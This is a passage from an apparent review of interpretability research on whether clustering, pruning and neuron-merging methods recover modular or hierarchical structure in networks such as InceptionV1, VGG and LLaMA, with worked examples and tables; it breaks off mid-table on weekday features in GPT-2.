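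However, a mask can only find a function that someone has already named. A researcher who looks for addition will find weights for addition, but won't learn that the network also contains something unexpected. Training the mask could also select weights that perform the function even though the full network uses other weights to compute it. Removing the masked weights, as in the table, guards against this. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) also used pruning to look for named subroutines, in vision and language models, and reached a more positive conclusion about whether networks divide tasks into parts.

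Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network, with pressure towards sparse weights, to compute five functions of two numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each function had its own set of outputs. They switched off one weight at a time, measured the change in each output, and kept the quarter of the weights in each layer that mattered most for a given function. The resulting subnetwork still computed that function well, but computed the others less well.

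An L1 penalty made these subnetworks smaller and more specialised, mainly in the later layers. One measure scores how far each weight's importance is concentrated on a single rule. Its median in the deepest hidden layer rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer remained largely shared. This is consistent with Patil and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary training leaves functions spread out and that sparsity helps to separate them.

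The fifth rule has two natural hierarchies, because a(a + b) equals a² + ab. Shi and colleagues built both from the extracted parts. In one, they fed the output of the addition part into the multiplication part. In the other, they added the outputs of the squaring and multiplication parts. Both worked without retraining, and the first was slightly more accurate. But the researchers made these connections themselves, so the result does not show which hierarchy, if either, the network uses for the fifth rule.

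### Planting structure in the network itself

To avoid this ambiguity, researchers can build the structure into the network as well as the task. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks with separate blocks of units between fully connected layers, trained on tasks made of four known functions. The paper compares the output of each block with the function it was supposed to learn. When the blocks were five layers deep, each one learned its function up to a change of scale. When they were shallow, the fully connected layers computed part of the functions, and the blocks' outputs no longer matched the intended ones.

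Counting modules would not have revealed the difference, because the number of separate blocks would have been the same in either case. A similar check would strengthen Neural Sculpting, whose success rates depend on whether the modules have the right connections. The truth table gives the value of gate A for every input, so one could test whether any unit in the corresponding module tracks that value.

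Golechha and colleagues found that separating blocks does not necessarily make them more specialised. According to *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), built-in modules are guaranteed to specialise only when the connections between them are extremely sparse.

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to create a known answer for larger networks. One is to translate a simple program directly into weights, and the other is to train a network so that its internal parts have to follow the program. *InterpBench* (2024) uses the second method to provide 86 small transformers with known circuits (transformers are the type of network behind modern language models). It also compares methods for tracing circuits on these networks, and reports that one clearly beat two versions of an older method but was statistically indistinguishable from a third approach.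 A merge tree of units could be scored against the same circuits.

Building in a structure this way is difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to this kind of benchmark. For 21 of them, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and another took too long to compile, which left eight. A benchmark made only of the successes may favour programs that transformers learn easily, so methods could look better on it than they would elsewhere.

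Other recent test networks have structure that cannot be captured by clustering units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's weights into components instead of grouping its units, and recovers the known mechanisms of three toy networks with small errors. One of these networks computes more functions than it has neurons, so no partition of its neurons could give each function its own group. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) uses four toy networks of increasing difficulty, most of which have overlapping circuits.

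*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tests its method on a toy network with deliberate backups. The method looks for the fewest components that reproduce the network's output, and it missed many of the redundant ones. To detect such omissions, the paper compares the damage from removing a component from the full network with the damage from removing it from the reduced version. If the damage is much greater in the reduced version, the full network probably contains a backup that the method left out.

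## Comparing groups with neurons already labelled by hand

A network trained on photographs has no planted hierarchy, but people can work out what each unit does, label it, and compare the groups with the labels. The best-studied candidate is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. A team at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 units in its first five layers into families, such as edge, curve and boundary detectors.

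### How the team labelled the units

For each unit, the team looked at a synthetic image optimised to activate it, photographs that activate it, its incoming weights and how the next layer uses it. They often found about a dozen units that detect the same thing in different orientations or colours, and treated these as a family. They spent months on the curve detectors but only a few minutes on many other units. They call the families ad hoc and suspect some are "real", but regard many others as categories of convenience.

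The curve detectors have the strongest support. They are ten units in the fifth layer, mixed3b, and each prefers curves in a particular orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these units detect curves, including evidence from photographs, drawings and weights.

For the photographs, one researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each activated one of the units. Nearly all the images that activated it most showed curves in the expected orientation. But strong activations are rare, and clear or imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the unit's total activation. In many of the other images, the team found faint curves that the researcher had missed.

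The team also drew artificial curves, which let them vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing the colour made little difference. When they rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector gradually stopped responding and the next one started. This supports grouping the units as a family as well as the individual labels, because it shows that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing.

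The weights fit this account, since a curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, at positions that trace out the curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand. These responded to drawn curves much as the trained units do, across a range of sizes and orientations. If the account left out something essential, the artificial detectors would probably have responded differently, though drawn curves are simpler than photographs.

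### A score corrected for chance

To use the families as an answer key, a researcher needs a score for how well a set of clusters matches them. A common choice is the adjusted Rand index, which compares pairs of units:

ARI = (n − E) / (M − E)

Here n is the number of pairs that share both a family and a cluster. If F of the T pairs share a family and K share a cluster, then E = FK/T is the value of n expected by chance, and M = (F + K)/2.

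Suppose a layer has two families of neurons, four curve detectors (C1 to C4) and four boundary detectors (B1 to B4). In each family, neurons 1 and 2 prefer shapes that face up, and neurons 3 and 4 prefer shapes that face down. The eight neurons form 28 pairs, 12 of which are within a family. The table also gives an uncorrected score, the share of pairs that the clusters and families both join or both separate.

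| Clusters | n | E | Uncorrected score | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {C1, C2, C3, C4} and {B1, B2, B3, B4} | 12 | 5.14 | 1 | 1 |
| {C1, C2, C3} and {C4, B1, B2, B3, B4} | 9 | 5.57 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| {C1, C2}, {C3, C4}, {B1, B2} and {B3, B4} | 4 | 1.71 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| {C1, C2, B1, B2} and {C3, C4, B3, B4} | 4 | 5.14 | 0.43 | −0.17 |

The last row groups the units by direction instead of by shape. Its uncorrected score of 0.43 is worse than chance. There are 35 ways to divide eight units into two groups of four. After correction for chance, one scores 1, 16 score 0.125 and 18, including this one, score −0.17, so the average is zero. The element similarity that Lange and colleagues used does not average zero for chance groupings.

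A merge tree's score depends on where the researcher cuts the tree. A tree that contains the four pairs in the third row scores 0.36 at that level, even though no pair mixes the two families. If the next two merges join the pairs by shape, the resulting two clusters score 1, but if they join the pairs by direction, the score is −0.17. Both trees have the same score at the lower cut, so a claim about hierarchy needs scores at more than one level.

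In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner used this index to compare ten similarity measures on 20 small test networks with known mechanisms. The clusters contained pieces of the weights rather than units. A measure of which pieces are active together scored 0.99, while one based on their effects on the output scored −0.01. On a separate set of 27 artificial examples, they scored about 0 and 0.36, respectively. A measure that recovers the known mechanisms in one kind of network may therefore fail in another.

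### What weights and activations recover in InceptionV1

Nobody appears to have published such a score for clusters of InceptionV1's units. The closest comparison involving weights is in *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021). From the fourth layer onwards, InceptionV1 divides each layer into four parallel branches, which cannot exchange signals until they rejoin. Voss and colleagues checked which branches contained the hand-labelled families.

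In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related units, including circle and spiral detectors, are in one branch that has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. The probability of this happening by chance is below 1 in 10²⁰. In the previous layer, all nine units that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the 256 units.

These two branches have the largest filters in their layers, which might suit them to certain features, but filter size cannot be the whole explanation. Voss and colleagues point out that the earlier branch has no curve detectors and the later one has no colour detectors.

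This only partly answers the clustering question, because the network's designers created the branches and no procedure discovered them in the weights. The match is also one-sided, since curve-related units make up less than a third of their branch, which also has many boundary, eye and fur detectors.

Voss and colleagues therefore looked at the first two layers, which have no branches. They took the absolute values of the weights between these layers and applied singular value decomposition, which can place units with similar connections close together. The main direction separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the second seemed to separate fine patterns from coarse ones. The same happened in a version of the network trained on photographs of places.

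This ordering matches a broad division in the hand-made labels, but Voss and colleagues judged the match from a plot, without a score or a comparison with shuffled weights. They also predicted from the second direction that a network with more branches would also separate fine patterns from coarse ones. When they trained a small network with four branches in its first layer, the branches divided roughly by both colour and fineness, which is better evidence than the plot.

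Clustering by activation gives a different result. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) grouped InceptionV1's units in two stages. The first stage puts units together if they share many of their 200 most activating images. The second keeps them together only if they are active in the same parts of those images. The first stage grouped the curve detectors, but the second separated them. On a picture of a plate, for example, one detector responds to the top of the rim and another to the bottom. The second stage would count as wrong if checked against the hand-labelled families, even though it did exactly what its definition of similarity requires.

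To recover the families, a measure has to count rotated versions of a feature as similar. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tried this in mixed3b with learned features, each a combination of units. Two features were scored by their best match under any of 32 rotations and reflections. On a two-dimensional map, the features formed clusters that "largely correspond" to the hand-made families, while features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder separated less clearly. Gorton also judged this by eye. The agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the measure was designed to group rotated versions together, and the team had used the same idea to define many of the families.

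Park and colleagues asked people to judge their groups instead of comparing them with the families. They showed 244 online workers image patches for six units at a time, usually five from one group and one intruder, and asked which belonged together. Workers wrongly included the intruder 11.8 per cent of the time for automatic groups and 6.1 per cent for hand-picked ones. The groups therefore look coherent, but the network may not use their members for the same purpose. When all six units were random, the error rate was 30.6 per cent. People readily see patterns among unrelated units, so families defined by eye also call for caution.

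### NeurFlow: groups linked across layers

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups units within each layer and links the groups across layers, forming a hierarchy in which earlier groups feed later ones. The paper applies this method to ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

NeurFlow builds a separate hierarchy for each class, starting from the output unit for that class and working backwards:

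- It finds the 50 image patches that activate a unit most.
- It selects the 16 units in the previous layer that contribute most to the unit's activation on those patches. These are its core neurons. To calculate a contribution, the method multiplies the earlier unit's activation by the average rate at which the later unit responds as the activation rises from zero.
- It repeats both steps for each core neuron, layer by layer.
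- It sorts each core neuron's patches into sets of similar images, using agglomerative clustering. A unit that responds to both petals and leaves would have two sets.
- It clusters the sets from different core neurons. Units whose sets fall into the same cluster form a group, so a unit with several sets can belong to several groups.
- It adds up the contributions between the members of two groups to get the strength of the link between them.

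Allowing a unit to join several groups avoids forcing a polysemantic unit into one. But most of the tests concern the choice of core neurons, not the groups. In the first test, Cao and colleagues removed a unit's core neurons and counted how many of its 50 top patches changed. This nearly always changed more patches than removing random sets of neurons of the same size.

In another test, they measured the network's accuracy after removing either the core neurons for a class or the same number of random units. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the core neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random units had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons also preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random units. These results are good evidence that the core neurons matter, but they don't test the grouping, because they would be the same if the method had then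 sorted those neurons into groups at random.

Cao and colleagues also compared their core neurons with the units that have the largest weights to the target, since the InceptionV1 team had chosen units to study by weight. The share of top patches that stayed the same was lower after removing the core neurons than after removing the largest-weight units, by 8.2 percentage points in ResNet-50 but only 1.3 points in GoogLeNet. Ranking units by weight therefore worked nearly as well in GoogLeNet.

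The most direct evidence for the groups comes from photographs that ResNet-50 wrongly classified as bees. NeurFlow found groups that seemed to represent pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Removing one group changed the prediction, while removing random units barely affected it. The images whose "bee" output fell most when a group was removed showed the feature that the group was supposed to represent.

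This links the groups to particular features, but random units are a weak control because any set of core neurons should matter more than they do. A stricter test would shuffle the core neurons among the groups and check whether removing the shuffled "petal" group affected pictures of petals just as much. Cao and colleagues did not compare their groups with the hand-labelled families either.

### When the answer key is wrong

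A low score against the families could result from bad labels. Automatic labels are especially risky because they often come from a fixed list of concepts. One unit in mixed3b correlates most with cats, but the InceptionV1 team think it detects whiskers pointing left. Grouping it with fine-line detectors might be right, but would lower the score if the unit were labelled "cat".

Hand-made labels have a similar problem with boundaries between families. The team's count of ten curve detectors excludes units that detect circles and spirals, but the 30 curve-related units in the branch comparison include them. A cluster of all 30 would match the broader set of labels but not the narrower one.

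Some units do not belong in any single family. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to split units into features. One second-layer unit, which the hand-labelling team could not categorise, contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. Another unit, in mixed3b, responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into two features that each responded to one orientation and a third that responded to both. When Gorton increased the pressure for sparse features, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the unit combines two separate detectors.

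The hand labels are also incomplete. The ten curve detectors leave some orientations uncovered, and Gorton found curve features that fill several of these gaps but no single unit represents. Some units that help represent these features may look unrelated to curves. If a clustering procedure grouped such a unit with the curve detectors, a comparison with the hand labels would count a correct grouping as an error. These are selected examples, though, and Gorton did not measure how many of the 1,056 labels need correcting.

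Gorton also found that even the feature most concentrated in the "curve" branch of mixed3b had only about 80 per cent of its weight there, and that many features seemed to be spread over several branches. The features most concentrated in the curve branch were still disproportionately curve detectors, so the earlier finding holds in a weaker form. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports further examples of specialised branches in the next five layers.

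The tests used on the curve detectors can help settle individual disagreements. If a procedure groups an unlabelled unit with the curve detectors, a researcher can show that unit drawn curves in the orientations that the other ten don't cover. A clear response would be a reason to correct the hand labels, while no response would count against the cluster.

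## Merging neurons that have nearly the same weights

Researchers can also test a group of units without hand-made labels, which are scarce, by replacing the group with a single unit and measuring how well the network still works. Chen, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, do this with Iterative Feature Merging (IFM), an algorithm that repeatedly merges the two units in a layer that have the most similar weights.

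Chen and colleagues use IFM to count the different units in a layer and to make networks smaller. They don't draw the merges in each layer as a tree, though one could, and they never claim to have found a hierarchy. It is still worth asking whether the sequence of merges could support one, because IFM, unlike most clustering, comes with a check of whether the merged network still classifies images correctly.

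### When one unit can stand in for another

Chen and colleagues first define when two networks have functionally equivalent features. Under this definition, one applies a reversible linear transformation to the activations in one layer of network B and feeds the result into the next layer of network A. The features are equivalent if, for every layer and every input, A's layer produces a transformed version of what B's next layer would have produced. The paper expresses this in category theory, a branch of mathematics about mappings that preserve structure, but readers can follow IFM without it.

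One way to find redundancy is to compare a network with itself and consider only transformations that reorder the units in a layer. Two units can then swap places only if they have the same activation on every input. The feature complexity of a layer is the number of units left when each set of equal units counts as one.

The definition uses a partial order, which can describe levels. One unit ranks below another if the second can replace the first. Chen and colleagues note that any two units ranked this way are equal, so no unit is strictly above another. The theory sorts units into sets of duplicates and defines no relation between the sets.

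### The distance, the merge and the stopping rule

Trained units are rarely exact copies, so IFM looks for near-copies. The distance between units m and n in the same layer is

D = ‖inₘ − inₙ‖² + ‖outₘ − outₙ‖²

where "in" and "out" are a unit's incoming and outgoing weights and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared differences. IFM replaces the closest pair with one unit, which gets the sum of their incoming weights and the average of their outgoing weights. If a unit already stands for several others, it counts that many times in the average. IFM then recalculates the distances and continues until

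smallest D > β × largest D

The researcher chooses β, and a larger value allows more merges. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.2.

Suppose a layer has three units without biases, and σ is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Their incoming weights are (1, 0), (1.1, 0) and (0, 1), and their outgoing weights are 1, 0.9 and −1. The distance between units 1 and 2 is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Unit 3 is at distance 6 from unit 1 and 5.82 from unit 2. With β = 0.01, the smallest distance is below the threshold of 0.06, so units 1 and 2 merge. The new unit has incoming weights (2.1, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0.95.

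IFM stops here, because the only remaining distance is both the smallest and the largest. Forcing a second merge would leave one unit with incoming weights (2.1, 1) and an outgoing weight of (2 × 0.95 − 1)/3 = 0.3.

| Input | Original output | After one merge | After a forced second merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.99 | 1.995 | 0.63 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.93 |

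The first merge hardly changes the output. The second makes it badly wrong for two of the three inputs but hardly changes it for the third, (1, 1). Whether a merge passes the check therefore depends partly on the test data.

Adding the incoming weights works because doubling the sum that enters a ReLU unit doubles its activation. For two identical units, this exactly makes up for averaging the outgoing weights instead of adding them. This merging rule would fail with sigmoid units, whose activations cannot exceed 1.

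Adding the incoming weights also distorts later distances. Take three identical units, each with incoming weights (1, 0) and an outgoing weight of 1. The first two merge at distance 0 and become a unit with incoming weights (2, 0), which is at distance 1 from the third. A tree drawn from these distances would have two levels, with a close pair joined to a less similar third unit. Since all three units are the same, the extra level would come from the merging procedure.

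D also depends on the arbitrary scale of a unit's weights, whereas the rescaled measures of Lange and colleagues do not. A ReLU unit with incoming weights (2, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0.5 is equivalent to unit 1, but the distance between them is 1.25.

### How much of a network IFM can merge

Chen and colleagues first checked whether near-copies exist in a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. They swapped units that matched closely, then moved the weights gradually from the original arrangement to the swapped one. The networks at both ends of this path compute the same function, but halfway along it, both units in a swapped pair have the average of their weights. Accuracy stayed level along the path. They also swapped the same number of units at random as a control.

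In the network's last convolutional layer, the smallest distance between the weights of any two of the 512 units was 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Units this close may be copies of a useful detector, but they may also be nearly dead. Training included weight decay, which shrinks weights that the task does not need, so two unused units can end up close together because all their weights are near zero.

IFM then removed 77 per cent of this network's parameters, and accuracy fell from 93.51 to 91.78 per cent. The loss is small for such a large reduction, although it means about a quarter more errors. The share of parameters removed is also larger than the share of units removed, because a weight disappears when IFM removes the unit at either end. A network that kept 48 per cent of the units in every layer would keep only about 23 per cent of its weights.

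IFM could remove up to 60 per cent of ResNet-18's parameters on CIFAR-10 without a significant fall in accuracy. In ResNets, Chen and colleagues merged units only in the last two blocks, where merging worked better. On ImageNet, which has 100 times as many classes, IFM could remove only about 5 per cent of the parameters in VGG networks and 10 per cent in ResNet-50. Units that are interchangeable for telling trucks from horses may not be interchangeable for telling dog breeds apart.

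Larger networks generally had more redundant units. The relation between redundancy and performance is less clear. In the first version of their paper, Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023) concluded that networks of the same design perform better when they have higher feature complexity. Their evidence was that the more accurate of two versions of ResNet-50 (80.86 against 76.13 per cent) deteriorated faster under merging. In the published version, they say only that more diverse features may explain that network's better performance, and a comparison of two networks can't support a much stronger claim.

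Feature complexity rose over the first layers of the VGG networks, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end. Layer width partly explains the rise, because VGG-16 has only 64 units in each of its first two layers, which limits how many different units each can have. The fall needs another explanation, since the last six layers all have 512 units. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may be discarding features or combining simple ones into complex ones, and don't decide between the two. Combining features is the closest they come to describing a hierarchy, but counting units can't distinguish it from discarding them.

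The counts are also hard to compare between layers because the stopping rule depends on the largest distance in each layer. One unusual unit can raise the threshold and allow many more merges.

### What a fall in accuracy can mean

Similar methods existed before IFM. *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) removed parameters without data, and *Neuron Merging* (2020) merged units in one step, also without data. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* nonetheless describes IFM as the first pruning method, to its authors' knowledge, that needs neither data nor retraining. Later work has compared such methods in enough detail to show what their accuracy figures measure.

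In *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) retested IFM against their own method, model folding. Folding clusters the units in each layer with k-means, using both incoming and outgoing weights, and replaces each cluster with one unit. When both methods removed the same share of weights from every layer, folding did much better at high compression. When both merged units only in the last two blocks of ResNet-18, as Chen and colleagues had done, IFM did slightly better than folding at low compression and worse at high compression.

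Wang and colleagues attribute IFM's losses to the strength of the merged signals. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the sum entering each unit with a mean and variance stored during training. Merging makes the stored values wrong. If N units each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of E with each other, the variance of their average is

(N + (N² − N)E) / N²

Averaging two units that have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 0.75 of the original variance, so the merged signal is too weak. IFM makes it too strong. Folding estimates the correlation from the weights and rescales the merged unit to compensate. A folded ResNet-18 still had an accuracy above 80 per cent on CIFAR-10 after 70 per cent of its weights were removed.

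A fall in accuracy after IFM may therefore mean that the merged units did different things, or only that their replacement has the wrong scale. Accuracy after merging depends on how the replacement is built as well as on which units are grouped. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) shows this more clearly by comparing two methods that both cluster units by their weights but build the replacement units differently. On pictures of clothing, the simpler method, which needs no data, works well at moderate compression, while the one that fits the replacements to data is better at high compression.

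Comparing merging with deletion helps show whether the merged units were dead, because deleting dead units would work just as well. Wang and colleagues found that deleting the units with the smallest weights left ResNet-18 barely better than chance at the level of compression where folding kept 80 per cent accuracy. *Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on more than 1,000 trained networks. Folding usually preserved more accuracy, especially at moderate to high compression, though the advantage occasionally reversed with particular training settings. Many of the units that merging removes therefore carry something that the network uses and that similar units share.

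Wang and colleagues also compared ways of forming the groups, applying the same correction for signal strength each time. On ResNet-18, k-means preserved accuracy better than agglomerative clustering under several linkage rules, and better than greedily merging the closest pair as IFM does. K-means should have some advantage because it can form new groups for each number of clusters, while the other methods can only join existing groups. But if the units fell into clearly nested groups, this restriction should reduce accuracy only slightly, so the result is mild evidence that the redundancy in this network is not nested.

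Language models have less of this redundancy. Wang and colleagues folded LLaMA-7B at a pruning ratio of 20 per cent, and its average score on four tests of reading and reasoning fell from 65.6 to 50.2 per cent. On the hardest test, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, its score fell from 41.9 to 26.4 per cent, which is close to guessing. Five compression methods that used data averaged between 54 and 63 per cent on the same four tests. Because accuracy fell so much, it would give little support to groups formed by merging this many units in such a model.

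### Cabins, wheels and trucks

To find out what the merged units respond to, Chen and colleagues used guided backpropagation, which traces activations back to the parts of an image that caused them. In the middle layers of VGG-16, separate groups of merged units responded to the cabins, wheels and containers of trucks. Other groups responded to parts of boats, and one responded to the legs of horses, cats and dogs. In the last layer, most groups responded to the whole image.

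These pictures show that some groups have a recognisable subject. But units with nearly the same weights respond to nearly the same things, so the units within each group are expected to agree. The pictures are also selected examples, with no random groups for comparison. The comparison matters because Park and colleagues found that people readily see common themes in random groups.

IFM gives no support for putting the cabin, wheel and container groups together under "truck", the kind of step that would turn a list of groups into a hierarchy. If a single unit replaced the cabin and wheel groups, it would respond to either part, and later layers could no longer distinguish the two. The forced merge in the three-unit example causes a similar loss.

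Preserved accuracy is therefore evidence only for the early merges in a tree, which join units that do the same thing. These merges shorten the list of functions but don't arrange it into levels. Only the late merges, which join groups that do different things, could create levels, and these harm the network. If IFM kept 48 per cent of a 512-unit layer, it would have made 266 merges with little loss of accuracy. A complete tree would need another 245 merges, which accuracy would not support.

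The damage from a late merge is not evidence against a hierarchy either. Cabin and wheel detectors might well belong to one truck module, in which a later unit combines their different signals. Replacing them with one unit would break the module, because the later unit would no longer receive two different signals. To test for such a module, a researcher would have to keep the detectors separate, remove both groups together, and check whether the network can no longer recognise trucks but can still recognise, say, boats.

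Small differences between near-copies may be meaningful. In the group that responds to legs, one unit might respond slightly more strongly to horses and another to dogs, and merging them would then be a real step from the specific to the general. Preserved accuracy is not evidence of this, because it shows that the network is as accurate without the difference. The researcher would have to show that these differences in response exist and recur in other networks.

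The number of early merges also depends on the size of the network. Wang and colleagues found that matched units in VGG-11 were more strongly correlated when its layers were wider, and that wider versions of other networks folded better. Training choices such as dropout may also produce near-copies. A wider network could therefore yield a taller tree without having more functions.

### Reading the order of removal as structure

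In *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, Mobahi and Bartlett (2026) go further than Chen and colleagues by treating the order in which units disappear as information about the network. They expect a network's general knowledge to survive compression longer than the rest, so removing whatever does the least damage at each step should strip away the "slack" and leave a "core".

HOPE describes a unit by its contribution to the next layer, which is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights. This solves the scaling problem in IFM's distance. The typical size of a unit's contribution, ‖f‖, is its capacity. HOPE estimates it without data by assuming that the sums entering the units follow a bell curve with the mean and variance stored for batch normalisation. The cost of deleting a unit is

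N‖f‖ / (E − ‖f‖)

where N is the number of units in the layer and E is their total capacity. In a layer of three units with capacities of 5, 4 and 1, deleting the smallest costs 3 × 1/9 = 0.33 and deleting the largest costs 3 × 5/5 = 3. A similar formula gives the cost of merging two units, and another the cost of removing a whole block of layers. At each step, HOPE takes the action with the lowest cost per parameter saved, then updates the costs.

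Mobahi and Bartlett tested the division into core and slack by teaching networks a second task. They trained image classifiers on 20 classes of objects, then trained them to read house numbers. For the second task, they froze the core, the units whose deletion would do a lot of damage. They let the slack units keep learning, but cut those units' connections to later core units so that the changes would not affect the core.

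| What could change during the second task | Accuracy on house numbers | Retention of the first task |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.1% | 7.5% |
| Only the final layer | 36.1% | 63.1% |
| Only the slack units and the final layer | 89.8% | 52.1% |

This is a better test of structure than accuracy after compression, because it uses the order of removal to predict which units can change without erasing the first task. Averaged over 20 pairs of tasks, the networks learned the new task almost as well as when all weights could change, and forgot much less of the first.

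A core and its slack are only two levels, and neither has an identified function. The researcher also chooses the boundary between them by setting the percentile of deletion cost above which a unit counts as core. None of the compared methods froze a different set of units. Freezing a random set of the same size, and cutting its connections in the same way, would show how much of the benefit comes from HOPE's ordering and how much from protecting any large part of the network.

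## Concept trees from groups of neurons in language models

Merging similar neurons did a lot of damage in Llama, so repeated merging would not produce much of a tree in a language model. Many of a language model's neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which is a problem for any method that assigns each neuron to only one module. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, let groups of neurons overlap and build a tree from the groups. This is the first version, under a different title, of the 2026 paper by Shafran and colleagues that described the JavaScript and Python features mentioned earlier.

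### Neurons in an MLP layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, h, for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. An MLP layer adds the following to h:

MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

Here kᵢ is the vector of neuron i's incoming weights, aᵢ is its activation, and vᵢ is the vector of its outgoing weights. Each neuron therefore adds the fixed vector vᵢ, scaled by aᵢ, to the output. Newer models also multiply the activations by a second signal, but the output is still a sum of scaled fixed vectors.

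### Finding groups that overlap

Shafran and colleagues run a model on a set of sentences and record the activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, which gives every neuron a weight. Each column of Y gives the amount of each feature in one token. The amounts in Y cannot be negative but the weights in Z can, so the method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF).

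Suppose three neurons have these activations on four tokens:

| | "Python" | "JavaScript" | "scripts" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Two features reproduce the table exactly. The first is (1, 1, 0), with amounts of 2, 0, 1 and 0 in the four tokens, and the second is (1, 0, 1), with amounts of 0, 3, 1 and 0. The first looks like a Python feature and the second like a JavaScript feature. Neuron 1 belongs to both, which an ordinary merge tree would not allow.

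But another pair of features also reproduces the table exactly: (1, 1, 0) with amounts of 2, 3, 2 and 0, and (0, −1, 1) with amounts of 0, 3, 1 and 0. Now the first feature is active on every programming token, and the second turns Python into JavaScript by replacing neuron 2 with neuron 3. We can't tell from the activations whether the right solution is a separate feature for each language or a general feature and a correction to it.

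The algorithm starts by filling Z and Y with random numbers, which can affect the solution it finds. It then alternates between two steps. With Y fixed, it calculates the best Z from a formula. With Z fixed, it multiplies each entry of Y by a factor that reduces the error and cannot make the entry negative. To keep the groups small, it also keeps only the largest weights in each feature (1 per cent in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and 5 per cent in the smaller GPT-2) and sets the rest to zero. This limit would not favour either of the two solutions above, since every feature in them uses two neurons.

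### Do the features match their descriptions?

For the main tests, Shafran and colleagues used 200 sentences about 20 concepts and extracted between 100 and 400 features per layer. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the tokens where a feature was strongest and asked it to describe what those tokens had in common. It then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five that did not.

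To compute the concept detection score, they took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and the model's activations on any token in each of these sentences. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the average for the fitting sentences to the average for the others. For example, averages of 0.3 and 0.15 give a score of ln 2, or about 0.69.

More than 75 per cent of the features scored above zero across the layers and models. This is a weak test, because a feature with a meaningless description should score above zero about half the time. The scores were similar to or better than those of published sparse autoencoders. They were better than those of autoencoders with the same number of features trained on the same sentences, though Shafran and colleagues had trouble training these on so little data.

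The steering test checks whether a feature affects what the model writes. Llama and Gemma continued the opening "I think that" while one feature was amplified at seven strengths, in both its positive and negative directions. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the described concept, and the best result for each feature was kept.

SNMF features steered better than sparse autoencoder features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on sentences without a concept from the average on sentences with it. That is a strong result for an unsupervised method. In later layers, however, the descriptions came from the words that a feature's weights promote, so some success there was to be expected from the weights alone. The comparison also lacked a control using random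 groups of neurons of the same size.

### What the weekdays share

Shafran and colleagues then looked at seven features, one for each day of the week, and counted how many of their strongest neurons each pair shared. All seven had a core of neurons in common, and Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the working days. The seven overlapped little with randomly chosen features.

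To test what these neurons do, they amplified the core in GPT-2 Large, and separately the neurons exclusive to each day. They measured the change in the model's score for each day's name as the next word. (These scores are called logits, and adding 5.8 to one multiplies the word's odds against an unaffected word by about 330.)

| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Changes for the other six days |
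|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
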